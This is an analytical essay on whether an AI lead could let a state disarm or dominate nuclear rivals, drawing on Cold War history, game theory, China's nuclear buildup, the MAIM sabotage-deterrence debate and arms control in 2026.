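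The cycle is too favourable to the attacker because it assumes that the attacker always knows about the latest countermeasure and whether its own forces can defeat it. The defender can also use several countermeasures at once and keep others in reserve. If it used four independent countermeasures and each was defeated 75 per cent of the time, all four would be defeated at once only 32 per cent of the time. The attacker would still have to recognise when that was the case, and its leader would have to trust the assessment enough to start a nuclear war before the defender changed its defences.

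Generous and colleagues recommend a similar approach for the United States. They doubt that modifying existing weapons would remove every weakness AI might find, and think it safer to prepare many different means of retaliation, including designs the United States developed but never deployed. A flaw in one would then be less likely to affect the others. They acknowledge that this could start a destabilising arms race.

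Pimpale thinks building more missiles would also protect the weaker side at first, because nuclear weapons are a mature technology. How long that side could keep adding missiles depends on the cost-exchange ratio.

### China, Russia and the smaller nuclear states

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear weapons mainly give a threatened state time. As long as a first strike looks too uncertain to attempt, the state can invest in better ways to retaliate, which keeps the strike uncertain for longer. But this works only if the state has the technology and industry to use the time well.

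The essay concludes that the United States probably could not disarm China even after winning the race to advanced AI. China's models are months behind, its factories are excellent, and it could use its own AI to design countermeasures. China is most vulnerable at the start of the race, because a sudden American advance might come while most of its submarines are in port and most of its warheads are in storage. It could change both practices without AI.

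Russia begins in a stronger position, with more submarines, hundreds of missiles ready to launch and long experience of dispersing its forces. Its weakness is AI, but the models available to it have so far trailed the best by much less than the several years Pimpale expects. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. Russia could use such a model to look for flaws in its own forces, but it would need enough chips to run the model at scale, and the foreign companies that publish these models could stop doing so. Its military might also worry about hidden faults in another country's software.

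The essay predicts that Russia will eventually become obsolete because it can't turn the time it gains into better technology. That is plausible over decades if advanced AI transforms the American and Chinese economies, but it is a poor reason to expect a successful first strike in the next few years, when Russia's submarines and mobile launchers would still be hard to find.

An AI lead would probably matter soonest against small arsenals. North Korea, for example, has perhaps 50 warheads and no missile submarine on regular patrol. An attacker would need far fewer sensors and interceptors than it would against China, so production bottlenecks would delay it less. Better analysis of existing satellite images might add more to such an attack than any new weapon. North Korea's tunnels would still be difficult to search, but its government has little AI to help it work out what the United States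 can see.

Britain and France have much better technology, but each usually has only one missile submarine at sea. An enemy that could find that submarine could remove most of the country's ability to retaliate. But both countries are allied with the United States, and North Korea has had a defence treaty with China since 1961. Pimpale is unsure whether Britain and France would go to war with China over an attack on the United States. An attacker would be similarly unsure whether a small state's ally would retaliate on its behalf, so to be safe, the attacker would have to be able to disarm the ally too.

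## Would the power to disarm a rival bring dominance?

A state that could disarm its rivals would still have to make them obey. Early in the Cold War, the United States came closest to having the ability to disarm its rivals. It had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years. Its officials studied a first strike on the Soviet Union in 1961 and considered destroying China's nuclear programme before China tested a bomb in 1964, but no president ordered an attack.

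### The American monopoly

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from July 1945 to August 1949. American leaders knew it would end but not when, and forecasts of the first Soviet bomb shaped many of their decisions, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. In the summer of 1949, the CIA still thought the most likely date for that bomb was mid-1953.

In 1946 the United States had fewer than a dozen of the uranium and plutonium cores that a bomb needs, according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002), while planners thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. The United States also had too few teams to assemble the bombs it had. American bombers could reach Moscow only from bases in Britain or further east until the long-range B-36 entered service in June 1948. The B-36 was not fully operational until 1951, according to Sandboxx's *Could America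 have taken over the world after WWII*.

In May 1949 a committee of officers under Hubert Harmon, an air force general, estimated that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cause another 4 million casualties. The *Harmon Report* (1949) concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or critically weaken its leaders' hold on the people. Meanwhile, the Red Army might have overrun Western Europe.

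Some Americans still wanted to attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. The historian Gian Gentile found that the idea of preventive war was widespread and influenced planning, but that leaders often spoke of it cryptically because Americans believed so strongly in never striking first. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that American leaders did not expect the public to tolerate such an attack, and did not want another war or to be seen as aggressors.

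The monopoly was not much use for coercion either. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected it to bring a great geopolitical advantage, but Stalin saw the bombing of Japan as a move against the Soviet Union and became more hostile. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948. Truman sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but the city survived because aircraft flew in food and coal for almost a year.

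These years are weak evidence that a state able to dominate the world would choose not to. American leaders had moral and political reasons for restraint, but they also lacked the means to win quickly, so we can't tell what they would have done with 1,000 bombs and an undefended rival.

### The Berlin study of 1961

By the early 1960s the United States had far more bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. *Nuclear Strategy and Targeting Doctrine* (1999) describes early U.S. superiority as offering a "reasonable prospect of a disarming first strike". The best evidence of how officials saw that prospect is a study by Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff.

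In 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was threatening to give East Germany control over Western access to West Berlin. If fighting broke out and went badly, the only option in the American war plan was an enormous attack, which planners expected to kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population if the whole force took part. Kaysen (1961), in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, asked whether a president would order such an attack after losing a battle on the German border. He suggested a small surprise attack on the Soviet weapons that could reach the United States, with most American forces held back to threaten Soviet cities.

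Kaysen counted 88 points to attack: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 bases further forward, and 16 aim points at missile sites. Attacks on the forward bases could wait an hour, which left 62 points for the first wave. He thought 41 bombers could cover these and would kill between 500,000 and a million people.

He acknowledged that there might be more missile sites than American intelligence had found, that some bombers might be in the air, and that missile submarines might be at sea. Even if only a few megatons reached American cities, between 5 and 13 million Americans would die.

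Some Soviet weapons would probably have survived, judging by the study's own figures. The existing war plan gave each aim point an average 87 per cent chance of being hit by at least one weapon. At that rate, if failures were independent, about eight of the 62 would have escaped, and the chance of hitting them all would have been about one in 5,600. Surprise might have improved the odds, but Kaysen's plan also assigned fewer weapons to each target.

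Kennedy asked his generals whether a limited first strike was feasible. Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers, feared a Soviet surprise attack and advised striking first if war became inevitable. Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan for a massive attack. Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, reads Lemnitzer's reply as a tacit rejection of Kaysen's idea of a limited strike, which left Kennedy with no alternative to the existing plan.

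Kaysen did not recommend carrying out the strike. In a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said that he and his colleague Harry Rowen "weren't very confident" and only wanted to see what such a plan would look like. Other White House staff had criticised them for drawing it up. Kaysen accepted that having a plan might make an attack more likely, but thought it might be more dangerous to have no plan except one for a gigantic attack.

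Khrushchev dropped his deadline on 17 October 1961. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, gave a speech describing America's nuclear superiority. The speech came too late to have changed Khrushchev's mind, but he already knew how few missiles he had. Superiority may have helped the United States keep its existing position in West Berlin, but the Berlin Wall, which East Germany had begun building in August, stayed up for 28 years.

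### China before the bomb

China in the early 1960s was a much easier target, because it had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. Its nuclear programme alarmed Kennedy, and an adviser recalled him wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the facilities (Burr and Richelson, 2000, *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*). In an April 1963 study, the Joint Chiefs considered options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on the facilities (Burr and Richelson, 2001, *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*). They thought joint action with Moscow had the best chance of success, but Soviet leaders were not interested.

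The most careful analysis was Robert Johnson's State Department paper, *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities* (1964). It compared American and Taiwanese air attacks, sabotage by agents inside China, and a Taiwanese commando raid. Success might have discouraged India and Japan from seeking their own bombs. But the United States might not have known about every facility, and China could probably have rebuilt underground within four or five years. China might also have attacked Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and an unprovoked strike would have cost the United States support abroad.

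Robert Johnson also expected a nuclear-armed China to be cautious, so he did not think its bomb dangerous enough to justify such risks. George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued that Johnson had underestimated the threat, because losing two or three large cities would do far more harm to the United States than to China.

Johnson was right to worry about intelligence. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, and he thought the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou might be impossible to complete. By January 1964 the plant had produced uranium suitable for a bomb. The analysts also believed China's plutonium reactor was at Baotou, but China was building it at Jiuquan. In late August the CIA predicted that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year, but China tested one on 16 October.

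On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear facilities by the United States alone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. At lunch that day, Secretary of State Dean Rusk treated China's first nuclear test as inevitable, according to a *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) that CIA Director John McCone wrote two days later. The presidential election was seven weeks away, but Burr and Richelson think Johnson's strong wish to avoid a war with China mattered most.

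### Would the same restraint hold again?

The Chinese case is better evidence of restraint than the monopoly, because the United States could have attacked without risking nuclear retaliation from China. But in similar circumstances, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. By 1964, American leaders had also come to think they could live with a Chinese bomb, but a leader who expected a rival's AI to end their own country's independence might accept far greater losses to stop it.

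Better intelligence would remove some of the obstacles that Kaysen and Robert Johnson described, but allies would still be exposed to retaliation. In 1961, Soviet missiles that could not reach the United States could hit Western Europe, and today China's DF-26s can hit American bases in Northeast Asia. Allied governments might refuse to help with an attack that put their own cities at risk, and a president who ignored them could lose the bases and alliances that support American power.

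Moral and domestic limits depend more on who holds the advantage. In a discussion below *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, the essay's author argues that a government that cares less about its civilians will risk a strike with a smaller lead. Automation could make this worse, because leaders who no longer needed people to run factories or fight wars would have less reason to protect them. This is speculative, but it is a good reason not to assume that every leader would be as restrained as Truman, Kennedy and Johnson were.

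Even a successful attack would not give the attacker political control. Winter-Levy points out that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still lost both wars. Those were long struggles over who would govern, and an attacker might have a simpler aim, such as ending a rival's AI programme. But it would still need to check that the programme had stopped. If the rival refused to admit inspectors, the attacker would have to invade, keep bombing or accept the uncertainty.

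### Does nuclear superiority win crises?

A state might get what it wants merely by threatening a disarming strike. In 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies of whether nuclear weapons help states win confrontations, one by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig and the other by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. Their results seem to conflict.

| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
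|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear states since 1945, divided into 52 entries | More than 200 military threats, from 1918 to 2001, to make an opponent change its behaviour |
| Comparison | States with more warheads than their opponent and states with fewer | States with nuclear weapons and states without them |
| Success rate | Just over half for the superior side, about one in six for the inferior | About 20% for nuclear states, about 32% for the others |

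Kroenig explains the result through brinkmanship, in which each side runs a growing risk of nuclear war until one gives way. The side that would suffer less in the war can accept more risk. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are good for deterrence but bad for compelling an opponent to act. A nuclear weapon can't seize a disputed territory intact, and using one over a minor dispute would harm the attacker so much that few opponents believe the threat.

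Both findings could be true, because the studies count different things. Kroenig counts a state as winning a crisis if it achieves its basic goals, which may mean only keeping what it already has. Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change, and the nuclear states in their data often threatened countries without nuclear weapons. A state with a larger arsenal might be better at resisting pressure from a nuclear rival without being any better at taking things from other countries.

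Kroenig's 52 entries are also less evidence than they seem, because each pair of opponents appears twice, once from each side. That leaves only 26 contests, and some of them belong to the same crisis. The United States was the superior side in many of them, and it had other advantages, including a larger economy and stronger allies. Kroenig controlled for several such differences, but there are too few cases to reliably separate their effects from the effect of nuclear superiority.

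Both studies could also miss the most successful threats, because there is no crisis to record if a weaker state gives way before a dispute becomes serious. But a stronger state may start only the disputes it expects to win, which would make its weapons look more useful than they are.

Neither dataset includes a confrontation in which one side was confident that it could disarm the other without retaliation. Such confidence could make a threat far more believable, so the poor record of nuclear threats may not apply. But if the disarming strike depends on surprise, making the threat gives the rival time to disperse its weapons. The attacker would then need to be able to disarm a rival that was already on alert, which is much harder than winning with a surprise attack.

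### Small demands and other pressure

A leading state might dominate its rivals without touching their nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes how such a state could make a series of small demands, none worth a nuclear war. In the essay's example, the United States uses AI to build overwhelming conventional forces near Taiwan, while propaganda persuades Chinese officials that they would lose a war there. Sabotage that China can't trace slows its industry and weapons research, so the next demand is harder to resist.

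The war in Ukraine gives this idea some support. Western governments sent Ukraine artillery rockets in 2022 and tanks in 2023, and in late 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles deeper into Russia. Moscow made nuclear threats but did not carry them out, even after Ukraine occupied part of the Kursk region and destroyed Russian bombers on their airfields. A nuclear state can evidently suffer many separate harms without using its nuclear weapons. But fear of nuclear war helped keep NATO troops out of Ukraine, and none of these steps threatened to overthrow the Russian government.

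Nobody knows which demand will provoke a nuclear war. According to the essay, a leader's breaking point may depend on domestic politics or personal honour. If each demand had a 2 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, the total risk over 20 demands would be 33 per cent. An AI that predicted the rival's reactions well enough to cut the risk to 0.2 per cent per demand would reduce the total to about 4 per cent. But nobody could check its predictions beforehand, and the risk would probably rise as the demands came closer to threatening the rival's survival.

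Winter-Levy is also sceptical of pressure through sanctions, cyber attacks and propaganda, because these have a poor record against nuclear states on matters those states care about. Winter-Levy thinks resolve often matters more than power in these contests. A government fighting for its survival will usually run greater risks than one seeking an advantage. AI could make sanctions easier to enforce and cyber attacks more damaging, but the government fighting for its survival would still have more to lose.

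### Persuading the leader

AI could also try to talk a rival's leaders out of resisting. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively expects superhuman persuasion to work very well on a leader with no AI adviser. A leader with a good adviser should be safer, because the leader would trust it more than the AI attempting the persuasion, and the adviser would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

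That advantage disappears if the facts favour the stronger side. If China would lose a war over Taiwan, an honest adviser would say so, and China might give way without being deceived. If a state such as Russia relied on another country's AI models, it would also have reason to doubt their advice.

Persuasion is less promising as a way to prevent retaliation after an attack. It would have to work on everyone with authority to launch, at a time when they had strong reason to distrust messages from the enemy. It would also come too late to change what a prime minister wrote in a letter of last resort years earlier. Persuasion seems better suited to winning concessions one at a time, when the leading state can survive a failure and try again.

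### Outgrowing a rival

The slowest route is to become so much richer that rivals no longer matter. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* compares this with the end of the Cold War, when the cost of competing with the American economy contributed to the Soviet Union's collapse. It predicts that Russia will decline in a similar way. Smaller nuclear states could become dependent even sooner. North Korea already depends on China for coal and food.

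The Soviet example supports only part of this. Economic pressure was one of several causes of the collapse, and Russia inherited the nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy estimates that the American economy is now about 15 times the size of Russia's. Even so, the United States has limited influence over what Russia does on issues Russian leaders consider vital.

North Korea is a more extreme example. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output but can't make it do things it strongly opposes. If the American economy grew by 30 per cent a year and Russia's by 3, the United States would need about 18 years to reach a 1,000-fold advantage over Russia. It would need almost 30 years against a rival that grew as slowly as Russia but started with an equal economy. An advantage of that size has not been enough to control North Korea. China's leverage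 has not been enough either, since North Korea kept testing nuclear weapons and missiles after China voted for sanctions against it.

Nuclear weapons are only part of the reason North Korea has held out. In 1994, before North Korea had tested a bomb, the United States considered attacking its reactor at Yongbyon but did not, partly because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. China also does not want the government in Pyongyang to fall. But foreign forces helped to overthrow the governments of Iraq and Libya, which had no nuclear weapons, and that contrast suggests that North Korea's weapons now add a great deal of protection.

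North Korea has kept its independence, but it can't stop the United States from growing richer, developing better AI or putting more satellites in orbit. A leading state could treat Russia or China in much the same way, leaving it secure at home while taking control of trade, technology and space. Under Pimpale's definition, this would amount to a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader could also stop the rival from developing stronger technology of its own. A poor and isolated rival might never develop such technology, but one with China's factories and AI might, and the leader could not bomb its laboratories without risking nuclear retaliation.

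## How do states react when they fear being disarmed?

A state that thinks a rival will soon be able to disarm it has to respond before it knows whether it is right. It can protect its weapons, make them quicker to fire or, in the worst case, attack while it still has them. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

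### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational opponents could go to war only because each feared that the other would attack out of fear. In the imaginary case below, both countries prefer peace to war, but each would rather strike first than be struck first.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | Neither loses a city | A loses 50 cities, B loses 10 |
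| A strikes | A loses 10 cities, B loses 50 | Each loses 30 cities |

If A is sure that B will wait, A should wait too. If A is sure that B will strike, A should also strike, because it would lose 30 cities instead of 50. If A is unsure, its best choice depends on q, the probability it gives to an attack by B. A loses an average of 50q cities if it waits and 10(1 − q) + 30q if it strikes, so striking is better when q is above one-third.

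Each side's fear can increase the other's and push q past that point. Suppose A sees a 10 per cent chance that B's leaders are reckless and will strike whatever happens. A sees another 15 per cent chance that they would strike if they thought the chance of A striking was at least 10 per cent, and another 20 per cent chance that they would strike if they thought it was at least 25 per cent. If B believes the same about A, each side's estimate of the chance that the other will strike rises from 10 per cent to 25 and then to 45, which gives both a reason to attack. If leaders were slightly calmer, so that the 15 per cent chance was only 5, the estimates would stop at 15 per cent and both sides would wait.

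Forces that can survive an attack make the fear of being disarmed much less dangerous. Suppose state A would lose 45 cities if it struck first, 48 if it and state B both struck, and 50 if it waited and B struck. A should then attack only if it is about 96 per cent sure that B is going to.

Belief in a future weapon can have the opposite effect. In the example from the first table, A might think B is building a system that could disarm A in two years. If A gives the system a 50 per cent chance of working, and B a 50 per cent chance of using it if it does, A expects to lose 12.5 cities on average by waiting and 10 by striking now. This comparison depends only on A's beliefs, not on whether the system would really work. A could therefore start a war over a project that B might have cancelled a year later. B also has reason to worry once it understands A's position, even if it never meant to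 attack.

Neither Russia nor China is in A's position today, because neither could destroy the American submarines at sea. An all-out preventive attack on the United States would therefore be close to suicide, however frightened the attacker was. If striking now would mean losing 45 cities, a 25 per cent risk of losing 50 by waiting would not justify it. The fear of being disarmed is more dangerous in a crisis, when leaders may decide that war has come anyway and that they will lose any weapons they don't fire.

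States more often react by changing their forces. In the late 1950s, American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental missiles. The Soviet Union had only a handful in 1961, but by then the United States was rapidly expanding its own missile programme and keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock.

### What each response adds to the risk of accidents

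A larger arsenal leaves a state with more weapons after an attack, but its crews also have more weapons to maintain and move, which creates more chances for an accident. In Arkansas in 1980, a technician dropped a socket that punctured the fuel tank of a Titan II missile. The missile later exploded, killing one airman and throwing its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. Solid fuel has made this kind of accident less likely.

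Dispersal moves weapons away from known targets, but it also takes them out of their best-guarded storage sites. The United States took dispersal to an extreme by keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. One collided with a tanker over Spain in 1966 and another crashed in Greenland in 1968. Both accidents scattered plutonium, and the United States ended the flights after the second. China would have to move warheads by road and rail during a crisis, when its crews would be rushed and its rival might mistake the convoys for preparations to attack.

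Launching faster leaves less time to discover a false alarm. In November 1979, a training program fed into American warning computers made it look as if a massive Soviet attack had begun. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed nothing. That check would have been much harder under a launch policy that gave them only two or three minutes. In 1960, Schelling argued in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that the best protection against accidental war was a force that could survive an attack, because its owner could take the time to respond carefully.

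Delegating launch authority lets a state retaliate even if its leaders are killed, but it also lets more people start a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that had lost contact with Moscow and was carrying a nuclear torpedo. By one crew member's account, the captain ordered the crew to ready the torpedo before other officers calmed him. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which are also the least able to build reliable software for it.

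New delivery systems also have accidents, because engineers know less about how they fail. An explosion on Russia's White Sea coast in August 2019 killed at least five specialists and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. American officials linked it to the Burevestnik nuclear-powered cruise missile.

The safest responses, such as quieter submarines and deeper tunnels, are mostly slow. A state that expects to become vulnerable within two years can't wait seven for a submarine, so a sudden AI advance would push it towards launching faster and delegating launch authority. Decoys are an exception, because they are quick to build and fairly safe.

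### Why is China building so many missiles?

The Pentagon estimated in 2020 that China's nuclear warheads numbered in the low 200s, and the stockpile has roughly tripled since. Work on China's three new silo fields had begun by March 2020, so fear of today's AI can't have been the main cause of the buildup. The buildup is still the best current example of how a nuclear state behaves when it may doubt that its forces would survive a first strike.

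CSIS thinks China has consistently been motivated by the need for its arsenal to survive a first strike. Chinese strategists write about "asymmetric strategic stability", in which China can have the smaller arsenal as long as enough of it would survive to retaliate. They also worry increasingly about American non-nuclear weapons. The silo fields are out of range of American conventional cruise missiles, which fits this worry. But CSIS acknowledges that silos are a poor way to survive a nuclear attack. It suggests that China may hope a large silo force will make up for weaknesses that take longer to fix, such as noisy submarines.

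A second explanation is that China wants to use its arsenal for coercion, perhaps to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review warned that a larger force could give China new options for coercion. The best evidence for this explanation is the Pentagon's assessment that China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, which could arm the DF-26 missile. A state that only wanted to be able to retaliate against American cities would have little use for such small warheads.

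Some American commanders believe that China wants to match or overtake the United States, and some analysts emphasise its desire for great-power status. Kristensen and colleagues find no evidence that the build-up will lead to parity. The Pentagon previously projected that China would have 1,500 warheads in 2035. Its latest reports no longer include that projection, and even that many would be less than half the present American stockpile. Status is harder to rule out as a motive, because a government that wanted to look powerful might well build silos that anyone can photograph.

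Survival seems to explain the most, including the early-warning satellites and the quick-launch drills. It explains less well why China keeps so few submarines at sea, though Xi's distrust of his officers may be part of the reason. If China is mainly afraid, better American sensors and interceptors will probably make it build more. If it mainly wants to coerce its neighbours, American restraint may not slow it down.

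American fears about China's arsenal also have a mixed record. Kristensen and colleagues recall that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China might have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon later reported for that year. The Pentagon's 2020 forecast was too low. It expected the arsenal to double in ten years, but that took about two. Kristensen and colleagues add that a bigger arsenal could make Chinese leaders less worried about losing it, and so less likely to overreact. This is the calming effect in Schelling's argument, but it depends on whether the new weapons could survive a first strike.

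### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A state could also respond by attacking the AI project it fears. Hendrycks and colleagues base a theory of deterrence on this threat, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). States are discouraged from making aggressive bids for AI dominance because they expect rivals to sabotage their projects. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will arise by default, because great powers will not let a rival build something that could end their independence. They also recommend ways to make it more stable.

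Under MAIM, each state watches its rivals' projects, mostly by spying. The main danger sign is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A rival that detects it could first covertly interfere with training runs and, if that failed, physically attack data centres. To keep escalation under control, states would explain beforehand what they might attack and why, build data centres far from cities, and eventually let others inspect them. They would also avoid protecting the data centres so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance.

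Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on stopping the project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because those efforts led to American air strikes in 2025, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

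It is hard to draw a red line for AI because nobody can say exactly when a project becomes intolerable to rivals, whereas a nuclear explosion is unmistakable. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear deterrence works partly because it has a clear red line. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds that the leading state could expand its computing power in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion, in which AI develops better AI, is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without precise ones. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that imprecise red lines deter attacks, because rivals may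 have held back for other reasons.

David Abecassis raises a different objection, that superintelligence might arrive only days or weeks after recursion began, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier limits with a wider safety margin. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which Abecassis wrote for MIRI, covers the conditions that MAIM would have to meet to deter.

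The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress. China's DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that owed much to better algorithms. A state might therefore miss a real breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project for a bid for superintelligence and attack it. Spying can also make things worse, because the methods that reveal a rival's progress can be used to steal its secrets. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is a fair defence of adding inspections, but it doesn't show that sabotage would hit the right projects at the right time.

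Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies working on frontier AI, many with several sites. A government that expected sabotage could spread training across many data centres or put some underground. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to bury easily. They seem right for now, though their argument weakens if better algorithms reduce the computing power a dangerous system needs.

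**Escalation and credibility.** To carry out a threat of sabotage, China would have to damage data centres on American soil and trust the United States not to retaliate more severely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, says that neither country could carry out the threat without using nuclear weapons. The earlier critique also noted that a state loses about as much by giving up its programme as by having it sabotaged. If losing the programme is the only penalty, the state may as well continue and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and that gradual escalation would give both sides chances to negotiate. Gradual escalation would help only if both sides agreed on the order of the steps.

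Delaney estimates a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he puts the chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and the chance that the United States would then back down also at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. These are personal judgements, but they show how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is fairly likely. His main reason for doubting the first step is that even superintelligence might struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. If China were confident in its submarines and mobile launchers, it would have less reason to attack a data centre.

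Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a government starting a war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They think war becomes more likely if the rival's AI is visibly and rapidly improving itself, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a formal model in which a credible second strike makes attacking first unattractive. The loser of an AI race has no second strike to threaten, so the pressure to act early is greater. This result holds only because the model assumes that the winner would dominate the loser completely, nuclear weapons included.

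*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry to recommend making AI systems and the industries around them more resilient. Schelling's reasoning partly supports this recommendation, since a data centre that is easy to destroy invites an early attack, just as an exposed bomber base does. But resilience also protects a project that really is a bid for dominance, and it would do little to reassure a rival that was falling behind.

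### Arms control after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits while the two countries negotiated a successor, but Trump turned this down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026). When the treaty expired in February, there was reportedly a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months (Lewis and Stein, *(Just Like) New START is Over*, 2026). In September the Kremlin called talks "long overdue" (The News International, *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?*, 2026), but by December no formal negotiations had begun.

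On 19 November, Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen. Their statement, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but sets no limits on any weapon. The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed arms control talks, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026). The five recognised nuclear powers have held a similar dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on arms control. One hopeful sign is that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that Russia and the United States make deep cuts first, as Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) noted.

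Low limits on missiles are not always safer. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling imagined a defender that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack. In the table, each attacking missile is assumed to carry one warhead and have a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| Defender's missiles | Share the attacker must destroy to leave 100 | Attacking missiles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One-half | 200 |
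| 400 | Three-quarters | 800 |
| 800 | Seven-eighths | 2,400 |

Either side could reduce the other to 100 missiles if each started with 200, but would leave it with far more than 100 if each started with 800. Missiles with several warheads weaken the protection that larger numbers provide, because one missile can attack several silos, so limiting those missiles would do more for stability than setting a low total.

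The Arms Control Association wants the five powers to freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze would hold China's arsenal at a size that CSIS thinks a first strike could almost eliminate, so China would probably want something in return. Trump told Fox News that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped building. That cut would still leave about 1,700 weapons in the American stockpile, almost three times China's total.

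**Interceptors.** The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each superpower to 200 interceptors, later 100, until the United States withdrew in 2002. A new limit could cover interceptors in orbit, which other states could count fairly easily if they could tell them from ordinary satellites. By the American Physical Society's estimates, 4,000 orbital interceptors could stop only two or three solid-fuelled missiles launched at once. That many would pose little threat to a Russian submarine firing 16 missiles. A limit of 4,000 would reassure China less, because the few mobile launchers it had left after a first strike might fire one at a time. CSIS suggests short-range interceptors, which could defend American missile silos without weakening China's ability to retaliate, because they couldn't defend cities.

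Limits on surveillance satellites look least likely, because governments also use them to check treaties and watch for attacks, and private companies own many of them. States could instead promise to keep attack submarines out of certain patrol areas, but a rival would have trouble checking that promise, since these submarines are built to hide.

**Military AI.** Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, so the 2026 commitments concern conduct and communication. In September, Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI dialogue, with an exchange due in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (Huizhong Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House calls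 the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). But it uses "super intelligence" for AI in general (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026), so the name doesn't mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence.

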